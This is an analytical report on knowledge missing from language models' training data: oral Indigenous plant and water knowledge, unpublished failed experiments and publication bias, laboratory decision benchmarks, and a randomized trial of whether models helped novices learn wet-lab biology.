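Even with such broad categories, more than 75% of the uses were each known in only one language. Public Health Post's *When Language is Lost* puts the share at 73% in North America, where one unusually popular use appeared in 30 languages. The share was 91% in northwest Amazonia, according to Mongabay's *Extinction of indigenous languages leads to loss of exclusive knowledge*. University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge* reports that threatened languages accounted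 for over 86% of the single-language uses in North America and Amazonia and 31% of those in New Guinea. Fewer than 5% of the plant species were threatened.

These figures measure how widely the knowledge is shared, not how much of it is unwritten. All 12,495 uses had been published before the study began, so a model could have learned some of them from those publications.

The 75% could also be too high or too low. The broad categories lower it by merging different remedies, as Cámara-Leret and Bascompte point out, and patchy fieldwork raises it. Suppose speakers of three languages all use a plant for fever, and botanists have a one-in-three chance of having recorded the use in each language. Of all such uses that reach the literature, 63% would appear under only one language, even though all three share them.

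Fieldwork in Amazonia is patchy. *The forest of knowledge under global change* (Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte, 2026) compiled 90,536 reports of plant use, medicinal and otherwise, from 700 works published between 1504 and 2023. Five cultures supplied 47% of the reports, and half of the region's roughly 400 Indigenous groups were missing from the literature. In this larger collection, 74% of uses were each reported from only one culture, well below the earlier 91%, even though the new study defined a use more narrowly. Better coverage may have revealed some sharing between cultures, but the two studies also differ in the kinds of use and the area they cover.

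Neighbouring groups can use many of the same medicinal plants. *Standard medical ethnobotany of Kohistan, North Pakistan* compares language groups in the region and reports that at least 63% of the recorded plant species were used by all of them. However, two groups can use the same plant for different illnesses, and this figure does not measure that.

### How much nobody had written down

*Ethnobotanical inventory of medicinal plants used by Cashinahua (Huni Kuin) herbalists* lists 467 kinds of medicinal plant that herbalists in the Peruvian Amazon told researchers about. For 79 of them, about 17%, the researchers found no earlier record of any medicinal use. The share of new uses was probably higher, because the herbalists may also have had unrecorded uses for plants already in the literature. One group of specialists can't represent the whole region, but the result shows that a lot can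 still be missing from the literature after five centuries of publications.

Knowledge of how to use plants can disappear before the language does. *When minority language persistence is not enough* describes Alpine valleys in Italy where people still speak their minority languages and schools teach the local words for nature. Yet in one community, the number of wild plants in use has fallen by 65% since the 1980s. *Nine Centuries, Seven Words*, based on villages in southern Italy, suggests that people first stop gathering a plant, then forget how to prepare it, and forget its name last. A dictionary or word list compiled when only the name remains would teach a model what a remedy is called but not how to make it.

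In Papua New Guinea, Indigenous languages and knowledge of plants and birds are declining together. Students' skill in their Indigenous language closely predicted how many birds and plant uses they knew, according to *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea*.

### The water managers of Bengaluru

Oral knowledge also covers water management. In Aeon's *Holes in the web* (2025), Deepak Varuvel Dennison, a researcher at Cornell University, describes the Neeruganti community of Bengaluru in southern India. For centuries, its members managed the city's connected lakes. They shared out the water, cleared silt and channels, and advised farmers which crops to plant depending on the rains. Distant dams and boreholes then replaced the lakes, and many Neerugantis found other work.

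Bengaluru now suffers both floods and water shortages, and several projects are trying to restore the lakes. A social worker on some of these projects told Dennison that they often ask Neeruganti elders for advice, which exists only in speech and in the elders' own language. Dennison also spoke to an architect who had hoped to learn to make a particular limestone-based brick, but the last artisan who knew how had died.

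This testimony comes from a few people and doesn't measure how much knowledge is missing. A model can learn, partly from essays like Dennison's, that the Neerugantis existed and roughly what they did, but it can't learn from such an essay what an elder would say about a particular lake after a poor monsoon. A fluent summary of a tradition is therefore weak evidence that a model knows what the tradition teaches.

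### No test has measured the resulting errors

Tests from 2025 and 2026 come close to measuring oral knowledge, but none does. The most detailed, *TreeProbe* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), covers Tibetan medicine, which has a written canon. Tibetan-speaking annotators extracted facts about 467 diseases from its founding text, the *Four Tantras*. Each multiple-choice question has one right answer and three wrong ones: a mistaken Tibetan answer, the answer doctors of traditional Chinese medicine would give, and the answer doctors of modern biomedicine would give.

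Guessing would score 25%. Qwen3.5-397B scored highest of the six models, at 60.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 58.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 40.6%. On questions about diet, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 15.7%, which is worse than guessing, so something must have drawn it towards wrong answers. On questions about lifestyle, where medical traditions may give similar advice, GPT-5.4 scored 90.7%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models tend to substitute another medical system for the Tibetan one. They measure this with

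ln[(C + B + 0.5) / (T + 0.5)],

where C, B and T count how often a model chose the Chinese, biomedical and mistaken Tibetan answers, and they treat any value above 0 as drift towards other systems. But two of the three wrong answers come from other systems, so a model that chose among them at random would score about ln 2, or 0.69. Only values clearly above 0.69 would indicate drift. The questions were also in Tibetan, with no English version for comparison, so weak Tibetan could explain many of the errors.

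The models also differed in whether they leaned towards Chinese medicine or biomedicine. Where models differ in this way, comparing their answers would reveal that something is wrong.

Other tests are smaller or less direct. Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) built the questions in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* from Indigenous sources in Nigeria and had native speakers check them. Models wrote fluently but did not show cultural knowledge to match, and multiple-choice scores hid this gap.

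*Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) compares stories by Claude Sonnet and Gemini with passages from three Indian oral traditions. Asking for the stories in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali instead of English made them less faithful by up to 27 percentage points. However, the study used only 10 to 21 reference passages per tradition, and imitating a story is a different task from knowing a remedy.

All these tests rely on material that somebody has already written down or recorded, so they don't measure the size of the errors models make because they lack purely oral knowledge. Those errors could be large for a farmer asking about a local lake and negligible for most other users.

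### How models could make rare knowledge rarer

Some researchers worry that models will also reduce the amount of uncommon knowledge that people record in future. The argument has four steps.

Dennison starts with models' tendency to favour common answers. If 60% of the favourite foods in the training text are pizza, 30% pasta and 10% biryani, a model asked for a favourite food may answer "pizza" more than 60% of the time. This exaggeration probably comes from later training on human preferences, which Dennison also mentions, and from settings that make a model choose likely words more often. Dennison blames next-word prediction, which is probably wrong because such training pushes a model towards calibration, which here means the 60/30/10 split. One common setting, a temperature of 0.5, squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which changes the split to 78% pizza,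 20% pasta and 2% biryani.

These answers then replace other sources. Dennison cites a study that found Google users in the United States clicked on fewer search results when an AI summary appeared.

The answers then spread into new writing. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that this can happen even when people write every word themselves. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and write an article around its list. Software that detects AI-generated text would not flag the article, and later models may train on it or find it through search.

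Finally, people record rare knowledge less often because fewer of them come across it or think it worth writing down. This step matters most for oral knowledge but has the least evidence. Bengaluru sidelined its water managers decades before chatbots existed, and Dennison agrees that AI speeds up the loss but did not cause it.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents an economic model in which AI can reduce a community's knowledge whether or not that knowledge is written down. When people work out a problem for themselves, they also add a little to what their community knows. If an AI system gives them a good enough answer, they make less effort and the community learns less. For example, if a farmer asks a chatbot about a sick cow instead of asking a neighbour, the two don't learn from each other. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) replies that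 the predicted collapse depends on how much people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured for this model. It also questions the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge.

### Peterson's simulation of knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024) simulated the whole feedback loop in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*. In the model, the truth is a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people choose whether to learn something the traditional way, learn it through AI, or learn nothing. The traditional way draws a sample from the whole distribution, while AI is cheaper but draws only from the middle. Public knowledge is an estimate based on the 100 most recent samples, and people earn more when their sample moves it closer to the truth. They can therefore notice when rare knowledge has become valuable and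 look for it.

Peterson measured the gap between the true distribution p and public knowledge q with the Hellinger distance,

H(p, q) = √(½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx),

which is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

| Price of learning through AI | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| Same as the traditional way | 0.09 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 |

Peterson describes the last two results as 2.3 and 3.2 times further from the truth. The second ratio doesn't match the distances, since 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

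The results depend heavily on two assumptions. In the default simulation, AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over 40% of the truth. When it omits only what lies beyond two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. The default also replaces the population every ten rounds, and each new generation assumes the public knowledge it inherits is complete. Without this turnover, public knowledge loses some of its tails but does not keep getting narrower.

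The simulation is also too optimistic about oral knowledge because it assumes that anyone willing to pay can still sample the whole truth in the last round. After the last brickmaker has died, nobody can learn the method, even by paying.

### Models' answers have become more varied

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied models' answers actually are. They asked 27 models about 155 topics using 200 differently worded prompts, split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. Their measure of diversity is

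D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. It gives the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. In the food example, D is 2.5 for the original 60/30/10 split and 1.8 after the model has exaggerated it.

Diversity mostly increased from older models to newer ones, except in Alibaba's Qwen family. GPT-5 had the highest average score of the models, 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored at least 3,110. Models gave more varied answers when they could draw on web pages, and larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

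These findings count against the idea that models' answers keep getting narrower. They don't refute Peterson, whose simulation is about what a society comes to believe. The diversity measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so higher diversity doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge. Some of the extra variety in smaller models could be made-up claims.

Wright and colleagues also compared models' claims about national figures and events with Wikipedia. For five of eight countries, the claims reflected the English pages significantly more than the local-language ones, and the reverse was true for none. The prompts were in English, which probably contributed to this result. All the topics had a reasonably good English Wikipedia page, so the study doesn't cover subjects that people only talk about.

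### Who should control the records

The obvious remedy is to record more of this knowledge before the people who hold it die. According to Dennison, the Indian organisation SEVA has documented more than 8,600 local practices in farming and animal care since 1992 by going from village to village. Cámara-Leret and colleagues put their Amazonian data online partly because communities have trouble finding what researchers wrote about them.

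One objection is that a written record loses the context that makes knowledge usable. Cámara-Leret told *Pesquisa FAPESP* that apprentice healers in northwest Amazonia spend years learning plant names together with myths, places and the relations between plants and illnesses. A table that pairs a plant with "digestive system" leaves all of this out, along with the dose. Ramesh Srinivasan, who worked with the Zuni people of New Mexico on digital museum records, argues in *Whose Global Village?* (2017) that databases designed by outsiders tend to impose the outsiders' categories on what a community knows.

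A second objection concerns consent and control. The Cashinahua researchers gave the herbalists printed copies of the records in their own language, and wrote that the knowledge was now becoming accessible "to all of humanity". This was considerate, but it gives the herbalists no say over who else uses the records. People who agreed to talk to a botanist also did not agree to have their knowledge used to train a commercial model, and nobody in the twentieth century could have foreseen that use.

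The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 in response to this problem. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles complement the earlier FAIR principles, which encourage researchers to make data easy to find and reuse. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, applies similar ideas. It built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that speakers contributed, and it licenses the data only for purposes that benefit Māori people.

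Supporters of open publication can reply that restricted archives help fewer people and may vanish if their funding ends. But a community has options between publishing everything and recording nothing. It can keep its own archive, sharing some parts and withholding others. It can also put its effort into teaching, for which Cámara-Leret recommends bilingual schools and community radio. Frontier models may then never learn the knowledge, but the community may want it that way, so not every such gap is a fault that developers should fix.

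Communities also need to find what is already public. *IKTRACE* (2026) describes software that searches academic papers for Indigenous knowledge. Three researchers who work with Indigenous communities judged 78% of the items they reviewed useful for community access. The communities have yet to do their own review.

### Whether a recorded practice works

A record that people use a plant for fever doesn't show that the plant lowers fever. Dennison's father had a tumour on his tongue, avoided surgery and secretly took a herbal oil, and the tumour disappeared. Dennison is right to remain unsure that the oil was responsible, since a single recovery can have many causes.

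The people who collect such knowledge rarely have the money to test it. Funders question the scientific basis of SEVA's practices, but research institutes see little reason to test them, and some suggest that SEVA pay for the studies itself. SEVA can't pay for tests because it struggles to raise money without them. Researchers have screened only about 6% of plant species for medicinal activity, according to *Pesquisa FAPESP*.

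Easier ways of checking reported uses tend to remove rare knowledge. Researchers often trust a use more when many people report it independently. *Traditional Medicinal Plant Knowledge in the Guba District of Azerbaijan* lists 193 species in its main comparison and sets aside 11 other plants that only one to four people in a single settlement had named. This is a reasonable precaution against mistakes, but it would also exclude a remedy that only two old healers remember.

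Developers of advice services face a similar choice. A senior leader of a chatbot service for more than eight million farmers in Asia and Africa told Dennison that the service omits many local practices, including some that might work, because they aren't in the research literature. Published advice isn't always right either, but it is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

A language model could describe an untested practice by separating the claim that people use it from the claim that it works. A researcher can check "Herbalists in this valley give this plant for fever" by asking the herbalists, but "This plant lowers fever" needs a trial. The model's answer could include the first claim, name its source and add that nobody has tested the second. That may be enough for a user deciding whether to try a harmless tea or a way of clearing silt from a lake. It is not enough for a patient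 with a malignant tumour, who may take the answer as a recommendation and put off treatment that works.

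## Unpublished records: failed experiments and laboratory archives

Researchers publish their successes far more readily than their failures, which mostly stay in notebooks, company archives and regulators' files. A model trained on journal articles therefore learns from a biased sample of what scientists have tried. Unlike oral knowledge, the missing results already exist in writing, so researchers can sometimes add them back and measure the difference they make.

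### How leaving out failures changes the record

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case. By the usual statistical standard, about 5% of the trials of a useless treatment will look successful by chance. If journals print only those 5% and the other 95% stay in file drawers, every published trial will wrongly report that the treatment works.

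Outsiders can rarely see unpublished studies. Drug trials are an exception, because a company seeking approval for a drug from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must submit all its studies of the drug's safety and efficacy, as *antidepressants beware the file drawer effect* explains. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of trials of 12 antidepressants with 12,564 patients and searched for the matching publications. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to be positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's reviews.

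The table uses the counts in Drug Store News' *NEJM report finds negative FDA reviews of antidepressants did not get published*.

| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Two things happened here. Many trials with poor results never appeared, and 11 others appeared in a form that made them look successful. To separate the two effects, let p be the share of all trials that were positive, a the fraction of positive trials that reached a journal, and b the fraction of the rest that did. The share of published trials that were really positive is then

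pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

With p = 38/74, a = 37/38 and b = 14/36, this is 73%. Missing trials therefore raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and favourable write-ups raised it further to 94%. Adding the 23 unpublished trials to a training corpus would not correct the 11 misleading papers, so 49 of the 74 trials (66%) would still look positive.

The journal articles also overstated the drugs' benefit over a placebo, by 32% overall and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs. A published advantage of four points on a depression scale would typically be about three points in the full record. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had held back the poor results or journals had rejected them.

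A language model might still answer questions about these 12 drugs correctly, because its training data probably include this well-known study. But nobody holds a complete set of results for most laboratory work, so nobody can publish a correction.

Asking models about experiments whose results are still private can test whether they expect too many successes. OpenAI has a small test of this kind, called Bio-Probe, according to the system card quoted in Stephen Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The company collected 21 unshared results from seven academics, and a model estimates the probability that each experiment supports a given hypothesis. If journals make models too optimistic, the average estimate should exceed the share of hypotheses that the experiments supported. With only 21 results, though, chance could easily shift that share by 10 percentage points,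 so the test could reveal only a large bias.

### Adding failed reactions from notebooks

At Haverford College in Pennsylvania, Raccuglia and colleagues used failed experiments to help train a program that predicts whether a mixture will form crystals through hydrothermal synthesis. In this method, chemists heat ingredients with water in a sealed container. The training data covered nearly 4,000 experiments, including failures that the team had to copy out of unpublished notes, according to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016).

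Because the notebooks were not enough on their own, the team added the chemical properties of the ingredients, according to Fierce Biotech's *machine learning tool mines lab notebooks for lessons from failed reactions*. A program can't use one amine's name to predict how a different amine will behave, but it might be able to use the first amine's properties.

The team then used the program to recommend reactions with new amines. According to the magazine ChemistryViews, 89% of the program's recommendations succeeded, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. The success rate did not depend on how closely the new amines resembled the old ones, so the program had learned more than a list of familiar molecules.

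The 11-point difference is between the program and chemists, so it doesn't measure how much the failures contributed. The failures were clearly necessary, though, because if every reaction in the training data had succeeded, the program could have scored perfectly on those data by always predicting success and would have learned nothing about which mixtures fail.

### Experiments that nobody tried

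Even a complete set of notebooks leaves out the experiments that nobody ran. In a later study from the Haverford group, *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019), Jia, Lynch and colleagues examined 5,010 published crystal structures containing 415 different amines. The 70 most popular amines, 17% of the total, appeared in 79% of the structures. The group's own notebooks showed similar habits. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions of one type, almost all at pH 8, the value in an earlier published recipe.

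The team tested whether popular amines work better, which could explain their popularity, and found no sign that they do. They chose 55 amines that were all easy to buy at similar prices, 27 of them popular and 28 rare or absent in the published structures. They ran 548 reactions, about ten per amine, using random combinations of acidity and quantity within sensible physical limits. They got at least one good crystal from 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and from 21 of the 28 others (75%), a difference that could easily be chance.

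The team then trained two sets of simple predictors, one on reactions that people had chosen and the other on random reactions. The best predictor in each set worked by looking up the most similar reactions in its training data. The team tested both on 110 new reactions with 11 amines that were in neither training set.

| Training data | Reactions | Accuracy | Successes correctly predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
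| Chosen by people | 467 | 69% | 46% |
| Chosen at random | 370 | 79% | 85% |

Only 41 of the 110 test reactions succeeded, so always predicting failure would have been correct 63% of the time. The predictor trained on people's choices was correct only six percentage points more often.

The experiment was somewhat biased towards the random data, because the team generated the test reactions at random too. The test was also small. The two predictors disagreed on 23 reactions, and the one trained on random data was right about 16 of them. If the predictors were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

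A follow-up with 100 more reactions gave mixed results. For two amines, each predictor predicted successes that the other did not. The one trained on people's choices was right 16 times out of 20, and the one trained on random data 12 times. For six other amines, only the predictor trained on random data predicted additional successes, and the team got at least one success with each. Random data seem to have helped mainly by revealing successes in conditions that chemists rarely try.

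The data from experiments that people had chosen already included failures, so a laboratory's archive can contain failed experiments and still be a biased sample. In this case, a published recipe had shaped what the students tried, so a bias from the literature also appeared in their private notebooks. No archive contains the results of untried experiments, so someone has to run those experiments.

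### What carries over to language models

These predictors were small programs that learned from tables of reactions. A language model also learns chemistry from textbooks, theses and online discussions, some of which describe failures, so we can't use the improvement in the Haverford studies to estimate how much records of failed experiments would help GPT-6 Astra. But the statistical problem is the same for both, because a list of successes doesn't show how often something works, no matter how many times a model trains on it.

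The farming service in Bihar is a closer comparison from outside the laboratory, because training a language model on local experts' corrections roughly doubled the share of important facts in its answers. The corrections gave good advice but didn't record failures, whereas a farm's own records might also show which planting dates had led to a lost crop.

Raw notebooks can also mislead a model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Notes2Skills* that scientists write them before they know what a result means. A single passage may contain a fact ("the reading dropped sharply"), a doubt about whether a reading is reliable and an idea for next time. An AI system that treats all three as equally firm may throw away good data because of a passing doubt. If it treats them all as tentative, it may keep data the scientist had firmly rejected.

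Their remedy is to label each instruction as a fact, a judgement or a suggestion, and to keep the label and the original wording attached to it. In tests on three laboratory sessions, it was the only one of seven setups that avoided both kinds of error. This is a very small sample, and a label records only how sure the scientist was, so it can't be used to check whether the scientist was right.

### Choosing the next experiment

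Researchers can also use private archives to test models on decisions that are unlikely to be online. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 tasks from real records in drug discovery and genomics. They work at Gamow Labs, a company that offers to produce such tasks for AI developers.

To build a task, the team found a point in the archive where a laboratory had made a decision. They collected the records that existed then and withheld the laboratory's interpretation and choice. An agent (a model that can open files and run programs by itself) had to interpret the records and commit to a next step. The team wrote 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. They reworked tasks that a model passed easily and had biologists check every task.

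GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Grok 4.7, Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 18% and 30%. Each agent tried each task once. These scores are a poor estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary laboratory work, because the team removed easy tasks.

The agents interpreted old experiments much better than they chose new ones. On average, they met 47% of the criteria for identifying something, such as what a measurement represented, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

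In one drug-response task, a compound that kills cells also strongly activated a signalling system called NF-κB. The records did not show whether this signal caused the deaths or accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed the experiment that would tell these apart, but ranked it second.

The agents also tended to fail on the same criteria. All five failed 182 of the 406 criteria, compared with about 59 expected if they had failed independently at their average rates. They also all met 31 criteria, compared with about one expected by chance. Some criteria were evidently much harder than others, which could explain much of both results.

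### What the one-sentence hints reveal

Reilly and colleagues tested whether the agents lacked the necessary knowledge. For each of five central decisions that every agent had got wrong, they gave GPT-6 Astra one extra sentence that pointed to evidence it already had without stating the answer. It then got all five right. The table shows its score on each whole task.

| Task | Without the hint | With the hint |
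|---|---|---|
| Next two experiments on a drug response | 20% | 75% |
| Review of a chromosome model | 23% | 64% |
| Search for possible protein-coding transcripts | 50% | 82% |
| Comparison of DNA patterns across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choice of conditions for preparing DNA | 35% | 40% |

The team ran each hinted task only once and did not report a control with an irrelevant sentence. Some decisions might have changed on a second attempt anyway, but chance is unlikely to explain all five changes. Even if each decision had a 50% chance of changing, all five would change only about 3% of the time.

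So at least some of the failures came from poor judgement rather than missing knowledge of biology. In terms of the four states of a fact, the model had the knowledge but misapplied it. Giving the model more papers or notebooks might therefore help less than giving it practice at making decisions.

Reilly and colleagues go further and say that the hints "add no biology". This is true of the drug-response hint, which was to rank first the experiment that could separate a cause from a bystander. It is less clear for the DNA task, in which agents had to decide how much cutting enzyme to use and for how long. All five chose the conditions with the larger typical fragment and ignored a large amount of uncut DNA. The hint given to GPT-6 Astra was to judge the whole range of fragment sizes. An experienced technician may do this automatically, but still had to learn what to look at, and people seldom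 write down that kind of laboratory know-how.

The hints also covered only five decisions, so most of the 182 criteria that no agent met remain unexplained. Some may depend on facts that only the laboratory knew, and others may reflect a laboratory decision that was reasonable but not the only good one, or necessarily the best. Someone could estimate how often the second explanation applies by asking outside biologists to make the same decisions from the same records.

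### Reading everyday results

Routine laboratory work is often messier and more ambiguous than the version in journals. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) argues that tests built from published figures may miss this ambiguity. Scientists usually publish their clearest images, so blurred and failed ones are rare in the literature, just as captions rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

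DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that OpenAI built a test called BioBasicsBench with Ligo, which designs enzymes. The test has 100 tasks drawn from real experiments, with images of gels, bacterial colonies and cells, along with instrument readings. A model has to interpret the data, notice errors and decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion. With a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.8%.

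In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to choose a bacterial colony using a test that sorts pieces of DNA by length into visible bands. It correctly distinguished two patterns of bands but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong colony. In another task, it counted the colonies on a plate but missed some and counted some empty spots as colonies. Its total was about 12% too high.

These errors are weak evidence of missing records. The first is a mistake in reasoning about information the model had been given, and the second looks like the trouble models have with counting dots. More images of imperfect experiments might help with both, but BioBasicsBench doesn't test that. OpenAI sells the models it tested, so independent laboratories should repeat the comparison, preferably on their own images.

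Another test is closer to the knowledge that papers leave out. Scientists often have to adapt a published procedure to their own instruments and ingredients before it works. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes how Benchling, a company that serves biotechnology laboratories, collected such changes from thousands of real experiments and turned them into questions. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% and GPT-5.6 scored 47.1%. Typical mistakes included treating a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, and overlooking small changes in technique that can ruin an experiment. Singhal blames training on the clean results in papers. This is plausible, but the poor judgement seen in LabBench could also explain the mistakes, and this test alone can't separate the two causes.

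Experiments on automated equipment suggest that models can show poor judgement even when they receive fresh results. DeepTech深科技 also reports on AISLE, a project in which seven models planned 4,079 real experiments, such as mixing liquids to match a target colour. In some runs, the organisers secretly made the equipment dispense the wrong amounts partway through. In one such run, Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that the system had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round.

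### How developers obtain private data

Developers already pay for some material that isn't on the web, such as the professional work OpenAI commissioned for GPT-6 Astra. Their public summaries don't show whether their private data include failed experiments, repair logs or similar records.

The new benchmarks show how such records can become training material. Developers could use the procedure behind LabBench for reinforcement learning if they had enough tasks. Singhal expects reinforcement learning to help biology as it has helped programming, and Benchling is now preparing harder tasks.

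Low scores help both companies make the case for their services. Gamow Labs ends its report on LabBench with an offer to produce similar tasks at scale, and Benchling offers to help companies evaluate and improve AI. This doesn't mean the scores are wrong, but Gamow Labs and Benchling chose the records, wrote the criteria and decided which tasks were too easy.

Developers can also ask experts to write new material. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with doctoral-level training and industry experience. The scientists also wrote 19,020 scoring criteria, about 25 per task, and another 453 experts judged the quality of the finished tasks. LifeSciBench is a test, not training data, but it gives an idea of how much skilled work such material takes.

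The quality checks may also remove some of the rarest knowledge. Each LifeSciBench task needed either an answer that reviewers could verify or agreement from at least 90% of reviewers in the field. This protects the test from one scientist's mistakes, but it would also exclude a working technique that only a few laboratories know. Botanists may similarly set aside a remedy that only two healers mention.

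A third option is to produce new records. According to DeepTech深科技, Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, is building automated laboratories to collect data missing from the literature, including failed results. The company raised $300 million in its first funding round in September 2025. In a similar project with OpenAI, Ginkgo Bioworks used its automated laboratory to test more than 36,000 mixtures that GPT-5 had designed for making proteins without living cells. After six rounds of testing, the cost per unit of protein was about 40% below the previous best result. Automated laboratories can record failures as easily as successes and run the unpopular experiments that chemists leave out.

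How these data affect shared blind spots will depend on who gets them. If one developer buys exclusive access to an archive, its model may answer differently from the others, and a user who compares the models will at least see that the answer is in doubt. If every developer buys from the same few suppliers, all their models could improve but could also learn the same mistakes.

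## Hands-on know-how: a laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Even a complete laboratory archive leaves out much of what scientists do with their hands and eyes. A notebook may record that a technician threw a sample away because it looked wrong, without describing how it looked. Discussions of this tacit knowledge usually start with the 1966 remark by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is also the usual explanation when a model does well in written examinations but is little help at the laboratory bench. A large trial in 2025 made it possible to check that explanation.

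### Why some know-how stays unwritten

The classic demonstration is the sociologist Harry Collins's 1970s study of physicists who were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. Published articles described the laser, but none of the teams Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone. The teams that succeeded had all been in touch with people who already had a working laser, and some teams failed even with that help. One reason was that the articles left out details nobody had recognised as important, such as how short one connecting wire had to be.

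Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational knowledge goes unsaid for social reasons. People could explain it, but they keep it secret, take it for granted or don't realise that the listener lacks it. The length of the wire is an example.
- Somatic knowledge is in the body. A cyclist keeps their balance without being able to say how.
- Collective knowledge belongs to a community. Cycling through traffic also takes a sense of what local drivers expect, which people pick up by living among them.

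In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) use a similar division for laboratory work. They add that the skills people call tacit range from routine techniques, which improve with practice, to the judgement needed to diagnose undocumented failures, which takes years to acquire.

How well text can supply a model with missing knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge. Relational knowledge can be written down once somebody thinks to ask, much like the obvious facts that captions leave out. Somatic knowledge needs demonstration and practice, and text may never be enough. Collective knowledge changes with its community, so even a good written account goes out of date.

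### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of whether language models help untrained people learn laboratory skills that could be misused. Most of the team work at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology.

The trial enrolled 153 adults in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. Researchers then randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and the other 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' safety classifiers were off, so those filters can't explain the results.

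Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory work, and the organisers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. Participants knew the goal of each of five tasks but had to find out for themselves how to reach it. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

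| Completed | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

On the main measure, the groups differed by one person. So few people finished that the result provides little evidence for or against a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate.

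The models may have helped people grow cells. People who had them succeeded more often (68.8% against 55.3%), about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. If the models made no difference, a gap in success rates at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. For people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figure is 2.5%. Both figures count only chance results in the models' favour, and a stricter two-sided test would roughly double them. The team also compared several other tasks and found no significant difference in any of them.

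Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that on a typical task of this kind, people with language models would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% would succeed without models, the best guess is 28% with them, but anything from 15% to 52% would fit the data.

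The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them. That count overstates the evidence, because anyone who completes a late step has normally completed the earlier ones too, so an early lead carries through. In a separate analysis of how far people got, the probability that models helped was 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that a large effect is unlikely and a modest benefit plausible, which seems right.

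Most people had expected higher success rates. The team had planned for 18.8% on the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the average forecasts were 12% and 27%. Because the tasks proved so hard for both groups, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

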